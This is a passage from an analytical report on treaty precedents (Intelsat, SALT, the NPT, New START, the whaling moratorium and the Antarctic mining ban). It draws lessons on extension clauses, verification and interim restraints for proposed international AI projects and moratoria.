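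The agreement ended COMSAT's role in stages. The board had to begin a study of permanent management within one year and report within four, and an assembly in which each state had one vote had to settle the new structure within five. COMSAT's contract ended after six years whether or not anyone had met the earlier deadlines. The 1964 agreement had set no end date for the company's management. Forethought reports that COMSAT managed Intelsat for its first fifteen years, which is consistent with an end in 1979.

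A government that wanted a separate international system, such as a regional one, had to consult Intelsat's assembly, which checked whether the system was technically compatible and whether it would cause Intelsat "significant economic harm". The assembly had six months to respond and could only make recommendations. The agreement still referred to a single global system, but it gave members a way to build others.

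### Why the United States agreed

The United States could have kept the interim terms by doing nothing, so its consent needs explaining.

When talks on the permanent agreement began in 1969, the United States already had most of what it wanted from early control. It had cared most about the type of satellite. Geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the Equator, worked with simpler and cheaper ground stations than the medium-altitude satellites AT&T was developing, so they suited poorer countries and the American armed forces. Intelsat chose geostationary satellites and launched its first in 1965. A majority of votes therefore mattered less to the United States in 1969 than it had in 1964. This fits Forethought's account, in which the United States knowingly gave up later influence in exchange for speed and early influence.

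The United States also needed the other members for as long as the system operated. A satellite could not carry a call from New York to Paris without a ground station in France, and France had to build that station or let someone else build it. An international body allocated the radio frequencies, and every country had one vote in it. A member that quit would have hurt itself by losing its own satellite links, but Intelsat would have been of little use to the United States if many countries had left.

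The Cold War gave the United States another reason not to block the renegotiation it had promised to convene. It had wanted a shared system because it hoped to win over developing countries and score a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union, and obstruction would have undermined that aim. Competition from Intersputnik, the Soviet satellite organisation, probably mattered less, since it began only in 1971 and stayed small.

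Growing European capability probably had less effect than the parties had expected in 1964. Intelsat kept a near-monopoly on international satellite traffic for more than a decade, and regional systems became serious competitors only in the 1980s. Still, the Europeans pressed for the right to build separate systems, so they presumably hoped to use it, and the United States may have preferred to keep them inside Intelsat while they tried to build them.

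The link between votes and traffic made the American retreat easier. In its 1967 proposal, the United States acknowledged that the fixed shares would no longer match actual use by 1969, and suggested adjusting them every year. Under that principle, it could expect its share to decline as other countries made more calls. The 40% cap went further, because it applied regardless of how much of the system Americans used and paid for.

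The final terms were also fairly generous to the United States. It remained by far the largest voter, Intelsat's headquarters stayed in Washington, and COMSAT kept its role for six more years. A single case cannot show how much each reason contributed, but ground stations and the system's early success seem to have mattered more than European technology.

### Intelsat as a model for AGI

Forethought draws two main lessons from Intelsat for a project to build AGI. The first is that several countries can build a commercially and strategically important technology together and achieve their goals. The second is that the leading country can gain from sharing such a project. COMSAT raised $200 million from investors and had ordered Intelsat's first satellite before the interim agreement existed, so the United States could have gone ahead alone. Forethought does not argue that an international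 AGI project is desirable, or that Intelsat is clearly a better model than the Manhattan Project or CERN, the European physics laboratory.

It acknowledges four differences:

- AGI could be worth far more than satellite communications.
- Its military uses would be more important. Armed forces built separate satellite systems for their secret traffic, and even so American export rules made it hard for Intelsat to get technical information from them.
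- Governments have been less involved in developing AI than they were in developing satellites.
- The United States depends more on its allies for AI, particularly for Taiwanese chips and Dutch chip-making machines.

Forethought thinks the first and last of these could make an agreement easier to reach. Members might accept a small share of a very large gain, and the allies would have more to bargain with, though they might hold out longer for better terms.

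That is a reasonable argument about how such a project could start. The handover to the permanent agreement depended on other conditions, which Forethought discusses less. The procedure is the easiest of these to reproduce. It set a fixed date for a report and obliged one named government to convene the talks. Forethought's draft AGI treaty has a deadline but no convener, and a sentence or two could fix this. A rule letting the permanent treaty enter into force without every member would also help.

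An AI project would find it much harder than Intelsat did to ensure that the leading country still needed its partners when the interim agreement was due to be replaced. Every international call needed a ground station at the other end, but chips keep working after delivery even if their makers object to the voting rules. Forethought notes that American dependence on foreign suppliers could end once the United States owned enough chips to develop AGI. The allies might therefore have most influence before the project succeeds and much less when they negotiate the permanent terms. Data centres on allied territory would be a closer equivalent to ground stations, provided that the host governments could shut them down and the project could not easily manage without them.

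The leader must also be willing to give up control once it has had the early benefits. By 1971, American control of Intelsat mainly affected contracts, prices and the design of later satellites. Control of an AGI project could become more valuable after the project succeeds, and Forethought warns that the United States may be less willing to trade away later influence if its dominance grows. Forethought also leaves open whether members could enforce their commitments against a partner that had gained a decisive advantage.

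The Europeans accepted poor terms in 1964 partly because they expected to be stronger when talks on the permanent agreement began. Allies that expect to be weaker after AGI have the opposite incentive, to settle as much as they can before they join.

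## Nuclear arms agreements with expiry dates

Intelsat's interim agreement had no expiry date, so its members could replace it three years late and keep running satellites under it in the meantime. Three nuclear agreements did have fixed terms, with different results. The United States and the Soviet Union kept to their 1972 agreement on missiles for more than eight years after it expired. The members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty made it permanent in 1995, when its initial 25-year term ended. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 with no replacement.

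### A five-year freeze

President Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed two agreements in Moscow on 26 May 1972. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited defences against missiles and had no end date. The Interim Agreement limited the missiles themselves for five years "unless replaced earlier by an agreement on more complete measures". The Aerospace Corporation's *Interim Agreement* (2021) reprints the text with an official commentary, which describes the agreement as a "holding action" to allow time for further talks. The agreement had no provision for an extension if the talks ran late.

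Under the agreement, neither country could start building more fixed launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles after 1 July 1972. Each could add launchers on submarines, up to a ceiling, if it dismantled older launchers in exchange.

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based intercontinental launchers at signature | 1,054 | about 1,618, including those under construction |
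| Ceiling on submarine launchers | 710 | 950 |
| Ceiling on modern missile submarines | 44 | 62 |

The Soviet Union had the higher number in every row. The American government could accept this partly because the agreement did not cover bombers or the number of warheads on each missile, where the United States was ahead, and partly because the inequality was meant to be temporary. Article VII provided that the terms would not prejudice those of any later agreement. Congress still wanted a firmer assurance, and both houses passed a resolution in September 1972 urging the president to seek a future treaty that would not hold the United States to lower levels than the Soviet Union, according to NTI's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks Treaty (SALT I)*.

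The short term also made it easier to postpone disputes. The United States wanted to ban land-based missiles on mobile launchers, and the Soviet Union refused. Six days before the signing, the American delegation withdrew its proposal and declared that it would consider any deployment of such missiles while the agreement was in force inconsistent with the agreement's objectives.

The American delegation also backed the five-year deadline with a threat. It announced on 9 May that failure to reach a fuller agreement by then could jeopardise the supreme interests of the United States and that, if it did, this would be grounds for leaving the ABM Treaty. GATT's founders had no comparable threat to back their 1949 deadline. The United States did not carry out its threat when the five years ended, and it stayed in the treaty until 2002.

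The agreement entered into force on 3 October 1972, but the two delegations had already agreed that, until then, neither side would do anything it prohibited. The superpowers therefore first observed the limits informally, and did so again five years later.

### Observance without a treaty

Talks on the fuller agreement, SALT II, began in November 1972. Two years later, in Vladivostok, President Ford and Brezhnev agreed on equal ceilings of 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers, of which 1,320 could carry multiple warheads. The treaty was still unfinished on 23 September 1977, ten days before the Interim Agreement was due to expire. That day, the United States announced that it would continue to honour the Interim Agreement during the SALT II talks if the Soviet Union did the same. The Soviet Union made a similar announcement two days later.

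Either government could now abandon the limits without the six months' notice that the agreement had required. But the two governments could issue separate statements quickly, and doing so spared the American administration a debate in Congress over extending unequal limits.

President Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II in Vienna on 18 June 1979. The treaty would have run to the end of 1985. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, Carter asked the Senate in January 1980 to delay its debate, and the Senate never voted on the treaty. According to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*, Carter announced later that year that the United States would comply as long as the Soviet Union did, and Brezhnev responded with a similar statement. In May 1982 President Reagan, a critic of the treaty, promised not to undercut the SALT agreements as long as the Soviet Union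 showed equal restraint.

By then, both governments were observing one agreement that had expired and another that had never entered into force. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. to Honor Terms of SALT II Pact After It Expires* reported that the United States had decided to keep observing SALT II past its end date.

The limits lasted so long partly because they were generous. In a statement on 27 May 1986 (Reagan Library, 1986), Reagan complained that SALT II allowed each side 820 launchers for land-based missiles with multiple warheads, although the United States had only 550 when it signed and the Soviet Union about 600. The treaty also counted launchers rather than warheads, so the Soviet Union had been able to increase the warheads on its ballistic missiles from about 7,000 to more than 9,000 since 1979 while staying within a few launchers of the main limits. The treaty therefore restrained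 the two countries less than their long compliance might suggest.

As new weapons entered service, complying with SALT II meant scrapping more old ones. In 1985 Reagan dismantled a missile submarine, the USS Sam Rayburn, to give the Soviet Union more time to show comparable restraint. That year the conservative Heritage Foundation's *A Strategy for U.S. SALT II Compliance* warned that further compliance would require the United States to dismantle between 1,320 and 2,240 warheads on multiple-warhead missiles by 1991, while the Soviet Union would have to dismantle about 558 missiles, of which only 112 had multiple warheads. This comparison exaggerates the gap because it counts warheads on one side and missiles on the other. If those 112 missiles carried six warheads each and the rest carried one, the Soviet total would be about 1,100 warheads, not far below the lower American figure. Both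 countries would have had to scrap working weapons to stay within limits that no treaty required them to observe.

### How observance ended

In his 1986 statement, Reagan announced that the United States would no longer base its forces on the SALT limits. His main reason was Soviet non-compliance. He cited the SS-25, which he considered a second new type of intercontinental missile when SALT II allowed only one, and the encryption of data from missile tests. The Soviet Union maintained that the SS-25 was a permitted modernisation of an older missile. The SS-25 was also mobile, a category that the negotiators had deferred in 1972.

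The two governments could take such complaints to a commission set up under the ABM Treaty, but it could not impose a ruling. Reagan acknowledged in his 1985 report that some of the alleged violations had little apparent military significance, according to the Los Angeles Times. He worried that they would become precedents for more threatening ones. Reagan could have made the same accusations under a formal treaty, but he would then have had to withdraw from it or suspend it, whereas in 1986 he only had to change a policy.

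The United States stayed within SALT II's limits for another six months because it was retiring two old submarines anyway. It exceeded them on 28 November 1986, when it finished converting its 131st B-52 bomber to carry cruise missiles. White House staff planned the announcement in a document published as *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Poindexter)*. They admitted that the date for counting the bomber as operational was "somewhat arbitrary" and chose one that avoided the NATO ministers' meetings in early December. They also advised against presenting the step as a major new decision. Reagan approved the plan.

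The Office of the Historian's *National Security Decision Directive 260* confirms that Reagan's decision ended American observance of the Interim Agreement as well as SALT II. The Interim Agreement, which had a five-year term, had thus influenced American policy for more than thirteen years. Reagan offered a looser promise in its place. As long as the threat did not change significantly, the United States would not deploy more long-range missiles and bombers, or more ballistic missile warheads, than the Soviet Union.

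### The Non-Proliferation Treaty's vote on its own length

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) entered into force in March 1970. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia (originally the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and accept international inspections of their civil nuclear industries. In return, they receive access to civil nuclear technology, and all members undertake to pursue negotiations on disarmament.

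The American and Soviet drafts of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty gave it unlimited duration. Several industrial countries, including Italy and West Germany, did not want to give up nuclear weapons permanently without knowing how the treaty would work or who else would join. Under the compromise, Article X.2, a conference would decide after 25 years, by a majority of the parties, whether the treaty would continue indefinitely or for "an additional fixed period or periods".

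The conference could decide only how long to extend the treaty, not whether to let it expire at once. A government that disliked the treaty could withdraw under a separate clause on three months' notice if it cited extraordinary events. The closest the conference could come to ending the treaty was to choose one short extension, after which the treaty would probably have lapsed, because Article X.2 required only one such conference. The article had no rule for what would happen if no option won a majority.

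Majority voting was just as important. The treaty had 178 parties in 1995, so 90 votes were enough to extend it. If extension had needed unanimity, and each party had independently favoured it with probability 0.95, the chance of success would have been about 1 in 9,000.

The conference met in New York in April and May 1995. The United States and its allies had lobbied other governments for months beforehand, and more than a hundred countries sponsored Canada's proposal for indefinite extension. Indonesia and ten other countries wanted successive 25-year periods, with a conference at the end of each.

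Supporters of indefinite extension could have won a vote, but dozens of members voting against permanence would have weakened a treaty that relies on its members' continued restraint. The conference's president, Jayantha Dhanapala of Sri Lanka, therefore assembled a package that the delegates could adopt without voting. South Africa, which had recently given up its nuclear weapons, supplied many of the ideas.

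Under the package, members would hold preparatory meetings in each of the three years before every five-yearly review conference. They also agreed on a set of principles, which called for:

- a complete nuclear test ban treaty by the end of 1996;
- early completion of negotiations on a ban on producing plutonium and enriched uranium for weapons;
- "systematic and progressive efforts" by the nuclear-weapon states to reduce their arsenals.

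The United States, Britain and Russia sponsored a separate resolution calling for a Middle East free of nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction. It helped persuade Arab governments, whose main concern was that Israel had not joined the treaty, not to contest the extension. On 11 May the conference declared that a majority favoured indefinite extension and adopted it without a vote.

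### Did the non-nuclear states give up leverage?

The nuclear-weapon states kept only some of these promises. China tested a nuclear weapon on 15 May, three days after the conference closed, and France resumed testing in September. Governments finished the test ban treaty in 1996, but it is still not in force. Negotiations on fissile material for weapons had not begun thirty years later. In 2013 Egypt walked out of an NPT meeting in Geneva to protest the lack of progress on the Middle East.

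Egypt and many other non-nuclear states have complained that the 1995 extension of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect at once, while the promises made alongside it remained political commitments. The nuclear powers needed other members' votes to secure the extension. Since then, a dissatisfied member has been able to obstruct a review conference, but the treaty stays in force even when that happens.

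The complaint is fair about the timing, but it probably overstates the leverage periodic votes would have given. Refusing to renew the treaty would have freed the neighbours of non-nuclear states to build weapons, while the nuclear powers would have kept theirs. It would also have ended most inspections, because inspection agreements generally last only as long as a state belongs to the NPT. Egypt, for example, would hardly have been safer after helping to end a treaty that bound Iran and Libya.

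Periodic votes would still have given non-nuclear states more influence than they have now. The 1995 vote was valuable to them, even though hardly any wanted the treaty to end, because the nuclear powers cared how large and how willing the majority was. If the treaty had renewed automatically every 25 years unless a majority voted against it, the nuclear powers would have had to seek support again in 2020, with little risk of an accidental lapse.

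Nuclear arsenals have shrunk by more than half since 1995, but this is weak evidence that the promises worked. The United States and Russia made most of the cuts, which they had already begun for their own reasons.

### New START

START I, the last treaty with inspections between the United States and Russia before New START, expired in December 2009 while the two countries were still negotiating its successor. Their presidents promised to continue working in the spirit of START I, but inspections stopped until New START entered into force fourteen months later.

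Presidents Obama and Medvedev signed New START in April 2010. Sputnik's *The New START Treaty* (2026), an explainer from Russian state media, lists its limits for each country:

- 1,550 deployed warheads;
- 700 deployed missiles and bombers;
- 800 launchers and bombers, whether deployed or not.

Both governments declared in 2018 that they had met the limits. Russia disputed the American figures, arguing that the United States had wrongly excluded 56 submarine launchers and 41 bombers that Washington had classified as converted.

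New START had a ten-year term and could be extended by up to five years. The Biden administration and Russia agreed to the full five years in February 2021, two days before the treaty would have expired. The treaty allowed no further extension, so to continue it beyond February 2026 they would have had to amend or replace it, which in the United States would normally require the consent of two-thirds of the Senate.

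Inspections under New START stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026). In February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty, arguing that Russia could not admit American inspectors while the United States and its NATO allies openly sought its defeat in Ukraine. His government said it was not withdrawing and would respect the treaty's caps. New START therefore legally remained in force for its last three years, but the United States could not send inspectors to check Russia's compliance.

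In September 2025 Putin offered to observe the limits for one year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. The offer resembled the exchange of statements in 1977, but this time the United States made no matching statement. President Trump wanted a new agreement that included China. The day before the treaty expired, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that real arms control was impossible without China "because of their vast and rapidly growing stockpile". China has refused to join such talks, saying that its arsenal is much smaller than those of the United States and Russia (CBS News, *Russia says again that it will stick to limits on nuclear weapons*, 2026).

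New START expired on 5 February 2026. The same day, the United States and Russia agreed to restore a high-level military dialogue that they had suspended in 2021. In the podcast episode *(Just Like) New START is Over*, Lewis and Stein (2026) mentioned reports of a handshake deal to avoid drastic steps for six months while the two sides discussed a future agreement. Lewis and Stein saw little sign that the two sides agreed on what the future agreement would contain.

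On 11 February Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, told parliament that Russia would keep to the expired treaty's limits as long as the United States did not exceed them. *Russia Says It Won't Breach Limits of Expired Nuclear Treaty* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Newsmax, states that Trump had declined Putin's formal proposal. It also cites analysts who thought Russia wanted to avoid the cost of an arms race while its war in Ukraine strained its budget. If they are right, Russia's promise is more credible for now but would become less reliable if its finances improved.

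If the reported six-month deal existed, it did not lead to an agreement. On 5 August, six months after the expiry, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported in *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) that Washington had refused dialogue under current conditions. In July, Russia's envoy to the UN in Geneva, Gennady Gatilov, had blamed the lapse on American readiness to use a "breakaway nuclear capability", in the English wording of Sputnik's *New START Treaty Not Extended Due to US Desire to Maintain Nuclear* (2026). He probably meant the ability to put stored warheads back on existing missiles. In November the CSTO, a military alliance led by Russia, said it regretted that Russia's proposal had failed, according to Sputnik's *CSTO Regret That Russia's Idea to Keep Status Quo of New START* (2026).

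Most of these later accounts come from Russia, which has an interest in blaming Washington, though Reuters also reports that Trump turned down the offer. Russia has promised conditional restraint, but the United States has made no matching promise. Without inspections or data exchanges, outsiders cannot reliably tell whether both countries have stayed below 1,550 deployed warheads since February.

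### Informal continuation, permanence and lapse

| Agreement | What the text allowed at the end of the term | Checks available afterwards | Did the parties still want the limits? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interim Agreement, 1977 | Expiry; no extension clause | Satellites, as before | Yes, both | Informal observance until 1986 |
| NPT, 1995 | Indefinite or fixed-term extension, by majority | International inspections continued | Yes, nearly all | Permanent treaty |
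| New START, 2026 | Expiry; extension already used | Satellites; inspections had stopped in 2020 | Russia, conditionally; the United States wanted a wider agreement | Lapse, with a one-sided Russian pledge |

The wording of the extension clause mattered most for the NPT, because the members who wanted permanence could outvote those who did not. Either party to a two-country agreement can end its limits by refusing to renew them or by withdrawing, so a better extension clause helps only if both want to continue. A second extension of New START would have avoided a Senate vote, but so would the informal pledge that Trump declined. The limit on extensions therefore probably did not cause the lapse, although it removed the easiest way to keep the treaty if Trump had changed his mind.

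Verification helps explain why an informal arrangement worked better in 1977 than in 2026. The Interim Agreement limited launchers, and satellites could count missile silos and see submarines under construction. The ABM Treaty also remained in force, so the two governments still had a commission to handle complaints and a binding promise not to interfere with each other's satellites. New START's central limit depended much more on inspectors because satellites cannot count the warheads inside a missile. Promises to stay below 1,550 warheads in 2026 would therefore have given either side less assurance than the 1977 promises did.

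By the time New START lapsed in 2026, China's growing arsenal had become the main American objection to a limit that bound only Russia and the United States. Bad relations alone do not explain the lapse, since the superpowers renewed their informal restraint in 1980, just after the invasion of Afghanistan had stopped SALT II in the Senate. The United States then still saw the Soviet Union as its only serious nuclear rival. Other countries' weapons had caused friction even in 1972, when the Soviet Union claimed the right to build more submarines if America's NATO allies did. The United States rejected the claim, but the allied fleets were small enough for both sides to leave the matter there.

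Like New START, Finke's limit on computing power for AI can be extended only once, and either the United States or China could block the extension. If the limit lapsed, the two governments could still informally promise to observe it. For that promise to last as the American and Soviet one did after 1977, each government would need a way to detect large training runs without access to the other's data centres.

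## Bans that hold until a replacement is accepted: whaling and Antarctic mining

New START had an expiry date and no agreed successor. The moratorium on commercial whaling and the ban on mining in Antarctica have no expiry date, so governments that want to keep them never have to win a renewal. Both began as interim restraints while governments worked out how to regulate these activities. Diplomats finished a mining treaty in 1988, and scientists finished a method for setting whale catches a few years later, but both restraints stayed in place. They are the closest precedents for an AI moratorium that lasts until governments accept a safe alternative, which is roughly what MIRI proposes.

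### The promise of 1982

The International Whaling Commission sets catch limits under a 1946 convention. The limits are in an annex called the Schedule, which members can amend. In 1972 a United Nations conference called for a ten-year halt to commercial whaling. The commission, which then had 14 members, refused because it preferred to manage each species and stock separately. Public anger about whaling grew during the 1970s, and the resulting campaign eventually won enough votes on the commission to pass a moratorium (California Coastal Commission, 2010).

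The commercial whaling moratorium is paragraph 10(e) of the Schedule, which the International Whaling Commission's *Amendments to the Schedule* gives in full. It sets catch limits for commercial whaling at zero from the 1985/86 season onward. The commission was to keep the ban under review, "based upon the best scientific advice". By 1990 at the latest, it was to make a comprehensive assessment of the ban's effects on whales and "consider modification of this provision" and new catch limits.

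The commission thus promised an assessment and a discussion, without committing to resume whaling or specifying what the assessment would have to show. Paragraph 10(e) is formally an open-ended ban with a review clause. In practice it works as an acceptable-replacement clause, because the catch limits stay at zero until the members adopt new ones.

The same amendments set a much narrower condition for several stocks of Bryde's whales, which had a catch limit of zero "pending a satisfactory estimate of stock size". A good survey could meet that condition, although someone still had to decide what was satisfactory.

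The commission also attached the 1990 review clause, in almost the same words, to its rules for subsistence hunting by indigenous peoples. Those rules allowed catches from stocks that could sustain them, and they too continued after 1990. The clause therefore did not favor bans over permissions, since both stayed in place unless the members voted to change them.

### The three-quarters rule

Amending the Schedule takes three-quarters of the members that vote yes or no. In 1982, 25 members voted for the moratorium, 7 voted against and 5 abstained. The moratorium needed 24 of the 32 votes counted and would have failed if two supporters had switched sides. Once it passed, the same rule protected it, because nine opponents of whaling among those 32 voters could block any amendment raising the catch limits above zero.

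In 2006, the members voted 33 to 32 to adopt a declaration that the moratorium was no longer necessary, but lifting it would have taken 49 of those 65 votes. If paragraph 10(e) had instead been due to expire unless three-quarters voted to renew it, the 33 could have ended the moratorium, because blocking renewal would have taken only 17 votes.

The 1990 deadline passed without a change to the ban. By then the commission's scientists had assessed only some of the stocks. The International Whaling Commission's *Amendments to the Schedule* (1990) lists two amendments from that year's meeting, both of which only moved dates forward. The commission's *Amendments to the Schedule* (1998) explained that the members had not modified the zero limits and therefore had to update the dates in the tables.

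### A procedure for setting catches

The scientists' main task was to design a safer way to set limits. Earlier methods had relied on quantities that scientists could not estimate reliably, such as how fast a stock reproduced. The new method, the Revised Management Procedure, needs only the history of catches and regular surveys of whale numbers. It sets a lower limit when the survey is less certain, and a limit of zero if a stock appears to be below 54% of its size before whaling.

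The scientists tested the procedure in computer simulations of a hundred years of whaling, with deliberate errors such as catch records that were too low or surveys that overestimated the stock. No one has yet devised as demanding a test for the safety of an advanced AI system. The scientists could run theirs because they understood reasonably well how whale populations grow and shrink.

The International Whaling Commission's scientific committee unanimously recommended the procedure in 1993. When the commission did not adopt it that year, the committee's chairman, Philip Hammond, resigned in protest. The commission accepted the procedure in 1994, but under its *Resolution 1994-5*, members should not implement it until the whole of a Revised Management Scheme was in the Schedule. The scheme would add inspection and enforcement rules to the procedure, and putting it in the Schedule required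 another three-quarters vote.

Scientists had produced an acceptable method for calculating catch limits, but the commission now also wanted proof that whalers would respect them. This was a fair concern, as Russian scientists revealed in the 1990s that Soviet fleets had killed well over 100,000 whales after the Second World War without reporting them. The simulations allowed for some false reporting, but no procedure can protect a stock if whalers ignore the limits.

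Talks on the scheme continued for twelve years. Members disagreed about whether every ship should carry an international observer, how to trace whale meat in shops with DNA tests, and who should pay. Some also wanted the scheme to restrict whaling for scientific research, which the convention leaves to each government. The hardest question was whether adopting the scheme would end the moratorium. Whaling countries did not want to accept expensive controls if catch limits would stay at zero. Several of their opponents would not allow whaling under any controls. In 2006 the commission acknowledged that the talks had reached an impasse.

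### Norway, Iceland and Japan

The convention lets a member opt out of an amendment by objecting within about three months. Norway, Japan, Peru and the Soviet Union objected to the moratorium. Norway kept its objection, stopped commercial whaling for a few years and resumed it in 1993. It bases its own catch limits on the commission's procedure, but with less cautious settings.

Iceland did not object in 1982. It left the commission in 1992 and rejoined in 2002 with a reservation to paragraph 10(e), though some members considered the reservation invalid. Iceland promised not to allow commercial whaling before 2006, or after that while talks on the inspection scheme were making progress. The promise would lapse if members completed the scheme but did not lift the moratorium within a reasonable time. Iceland had in effect written its own acceptable-replacement clause, with protection against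 endless delay. It resumed commercial whaling in 2006, the year the talks broke down.

Japan withdrew its objection after the United States threatened to cut its fishing quotas in American waters. It then hunted several hundred whales a year in the Antarctic under permits for scientific research. The International Court of Justice ruled in 2014 that its programme did not qualify as scientific research, but Japan missed only one season and resumed the hunts in late 2015 under a new programme. Japan also repeatedly asked the International Whaling Commission for an interim quota for its coastal villages. The commission refused in 1998, "as in previous years", and in 1999 it again refused a quota of 50 minke whales (International Whaling Commission, 1999–2000). The 1983 limit for minke whales in the Okhotsk Sea and West Pacific had been 421.

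In 2018 Japan proposed reopening commercial whaling for abundant stocks and making it easier to amend the Schedule. The proposal was defeated by 41 votes to 27. Japan left the commission the following June and began commercial whaling in its own waters the next day, but it ended its Antarctic hunts.

These departures weakened the moratorium but did not end it. For 1982/83, the commission had allowed a catch of 7,072 minke whales in the Southern Hemisphere alone. After Japan left, nobody hunted whales there commercially or for research, and the three whaling countries hunted mainly in or near their own waters. The exits may have helped the ban survive formally, because they removed the governments with the strongest reason to oppose it.

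### Bad faith or a change of purpose?

Whaling countries accuse their opponents of breaking a bargain. The convention's preamble gives its aim as conserving whale stocks so that the whaling industry can develop in an orderly way, and its text requires amendments to be based on scientific findings. The moratorium also referred to scientific advice. When that advice supported limited catches, the commission asked for an inspection scheme, and when talks on the scheme failed, the limits stayed at zero. The refusal of 50 whales fits this account well, since so small a hunt is unlikely to have worried many governments on scientific grounds alone. But they may have feared that one exception would lead to others.

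Defenders of the moratorium reply that members kept their promise to consider new limits, and did so many times. A government voting on an amendment may take account of its citizens' views, and by the 1990s many people in Australia, Britain and elsewhere thought killing whales was wrong regardless of how many there were. New members joined to protect whales, as the convention allowed. In 2014 the International Court of Justice described the convention as an evolving instrument. In 2018 the commission declared, by 40 votes to 27, that commercial whaling was no longer a necessary economic activity.

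The text supports the defenders. The accusation of bad faith is most convincing against governments that negotiated for years over observers and DNA tests after deciding they would never vote for whaling. It does not apply to governments that openly opposed all commercial whaling from the start. But a government that accepted the moratorium because it expected science to settle the matter had reason to feel misled, even if nobody broke a rule.

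An AI moratorium could change purpose in the same way. Governments might adopt it from fear that AI would escape human control, and later keep it because it protected jobs or because voters disliked AI. Governments that want AI eventually would foresee this and might refuse to join. The drafters could reassure them by having replacement rules take effect automatically once the science was ready, unless members voted to reject them. If the whaling moratorium had required a three-quarters vote to reject the limits from the scientists' procedure, whaling of abundant stocks would probably have resumed in the 1990s. But a moratorium on those terms might not have passed in 1982, when the actual one would have failed if two of its supporters had voted against it.

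### Voluntary restraint in Antarctica

The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 reserves the continent for peaceful purposes and sets aside disputes over territorial claims. Its negotiators thought it was too early to include mining, according to *Regulation of Antarctic Mineral Resource Activities*, a chapter of the official treaty handbook. In 1970 companies began asking whether they could prospect in the surrounding ocean. The question went to the treaty's Consultative Parties, the states that make decisions at its meetings. Scientists advised them that the risks of mining were great, but not great enough to rule it out from the start.

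At the eighth Antarctic Treaty Consultative Meeting in 1975, the governments urged everyone to refrain from commercial mining while they looked for agreed solutions. Two years later they made this a formal recommendation. Under its text, published in the Dutch treaty series as Tractatenblad's *Verdrag inzake Antarctica* (1978), governments would urge their nationals and other states to refrain from exploring for or exploiting minerals "while making progress towards the timely adoption of an agreed regime". This was an acceptable-replacement clause, since nobody had yet written the regime.

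The same meeting adopted interim guidelines for fishing, pending a permanent treaty on marine life, with a target date of the end of 1978. Governments concluded that treaty in May 1980, and it entered into force in 1982. The mining recommendation had no target date, and the regime meant to replace it never took effect.

The different defaults probably explain much of this. Ships were already catching krill and fish, and the interim guidelines only called for "the greatest possible concern and care". Anyone who wanted strict conservation needed the permanent treaty. The interim rule on minerals banned all mining, so conservationists already had what they wanted.

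### The mining treaty that no state ratified

Negotiations on minerals took six years and twelve sessions and produced the Convention on the Regulation of Antarctic Mineral Resource Activities, which the Consultative Parties adopted by consensus in Wellington on 2 June 1988. It would have banned mining except under its own procedures. Before allowing a project, governments would have had to judge, on adequate information, that it would not cause significant harm. They would also have had to establish that safe technology existed and that someone could monitor the effects and respond to an accident. A mining company would have been strictly liable for environmental damage, meaning it would have had to pay even if it was not at fault.

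The meeting that adopted the convention also extended the voluntary restraint, "pending its timely entry into force". This turned an acceptable-replacement clause into a successor clause, because the restraint was now tied to a finished text awaiting ratification.

For the convention to take effect, 16 of the 20 Consultative Parties that took part in the final session had to ratify it. These had to include every state needed to set up its institutions for all parts of Antarctica, which in practice meant all seven states with territorial claims. Australia, which claims about two-fifths of the continent, could therefore block the convention alone, as could France.

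Two accidents made mining harder to defend. In January 1989 an Argentine supply ship ran aground near the Antarctic Peninsula and leaked fuel, and in March the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil off Alaska. On 22 May, Australia's prime minister, Bob Hawke, announced that Australia would not sign the convention and would seek a mining ban instead, according to the Australian Antarctic Program's *The Madrid Protocol*. The Strategist's *The Madrid Protocol at 25* reports that he went against his officials' advice and faced pressure at home and abroad, including from the leader of the opposition. France's prime minister, Michel Rocard, joined the initiative in August.

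Nineteen states signed the convention but none ratified it, according to the New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade's *Convention on the Regulation of Antarctic Mineral Resource Activities*. Australia and France had decided that mining was incompatible with protecting Antarctica, so the convention's safeguards could not satisfy them. As with whaling, experts had said the activity might be acceptable under strict conditions, but governments then decided they did not want it.

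Because the restraint on mining had no end date, Australia and France could reject the convention with much less risk, keeping the interim rule while they negotiated something stricter. If the restraint had been due to lapse in 1990, rejecting the convention might have left Antarctica with no rules on mining, and Hawke's officials would have had a stronger case for accepting it.

Although voluntary, the restraint held for two decades. Governments gave up very little by observing it, because Antarctic mines would have been extremely expensive and no company had a deposit ready to exploit. The restraint is weak evidence that AI companies would observe a similar request, since they could profit almost immediately from ignoring it.

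### The Madrid Protocol

Governments negotiated the stricter rules in four sessions over just under a year and adopted them in Madrid on 4 October 1991. Article 7 of the *Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty* reads, "Any activity relating to mineral resources, other than scientific research, shall be prohibited." The protocol does not allow reservations, so no state could join and exempt itself from the ban as Iceland did with whaling.

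The protocol could enter into force only after all 26 states that were Consultative Parties on the day of its adoption had ratified it. It entered into force on 14 January 1998. The nuclear test ban treaty has a similar rule and has still not entered into force after thirty years. The rule probably worked for the protocol because none of the 26 states had to give up an activity it was already carrying out or thought essential to its security.

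Under Article 25, a state that wants to lift the ban must use one of two routes. The second is available only from 2048, fifty years after the protocol entered into force.

| | Amendment at any time | Amendment at a review conference, from 14 January 2048 |
|---|---|---|
| First step | All Consultative Parties agree | Any one Consultative Party can require a conference |
| Votes for adoption | All Consultative Parties | A majority of the protocol's parties, including at least 20 of the 26 from 1991 |
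| Ratifications needed | All Consultative Parties | Three-quarters of the Consultative Parties, including all 26 from 1991 |
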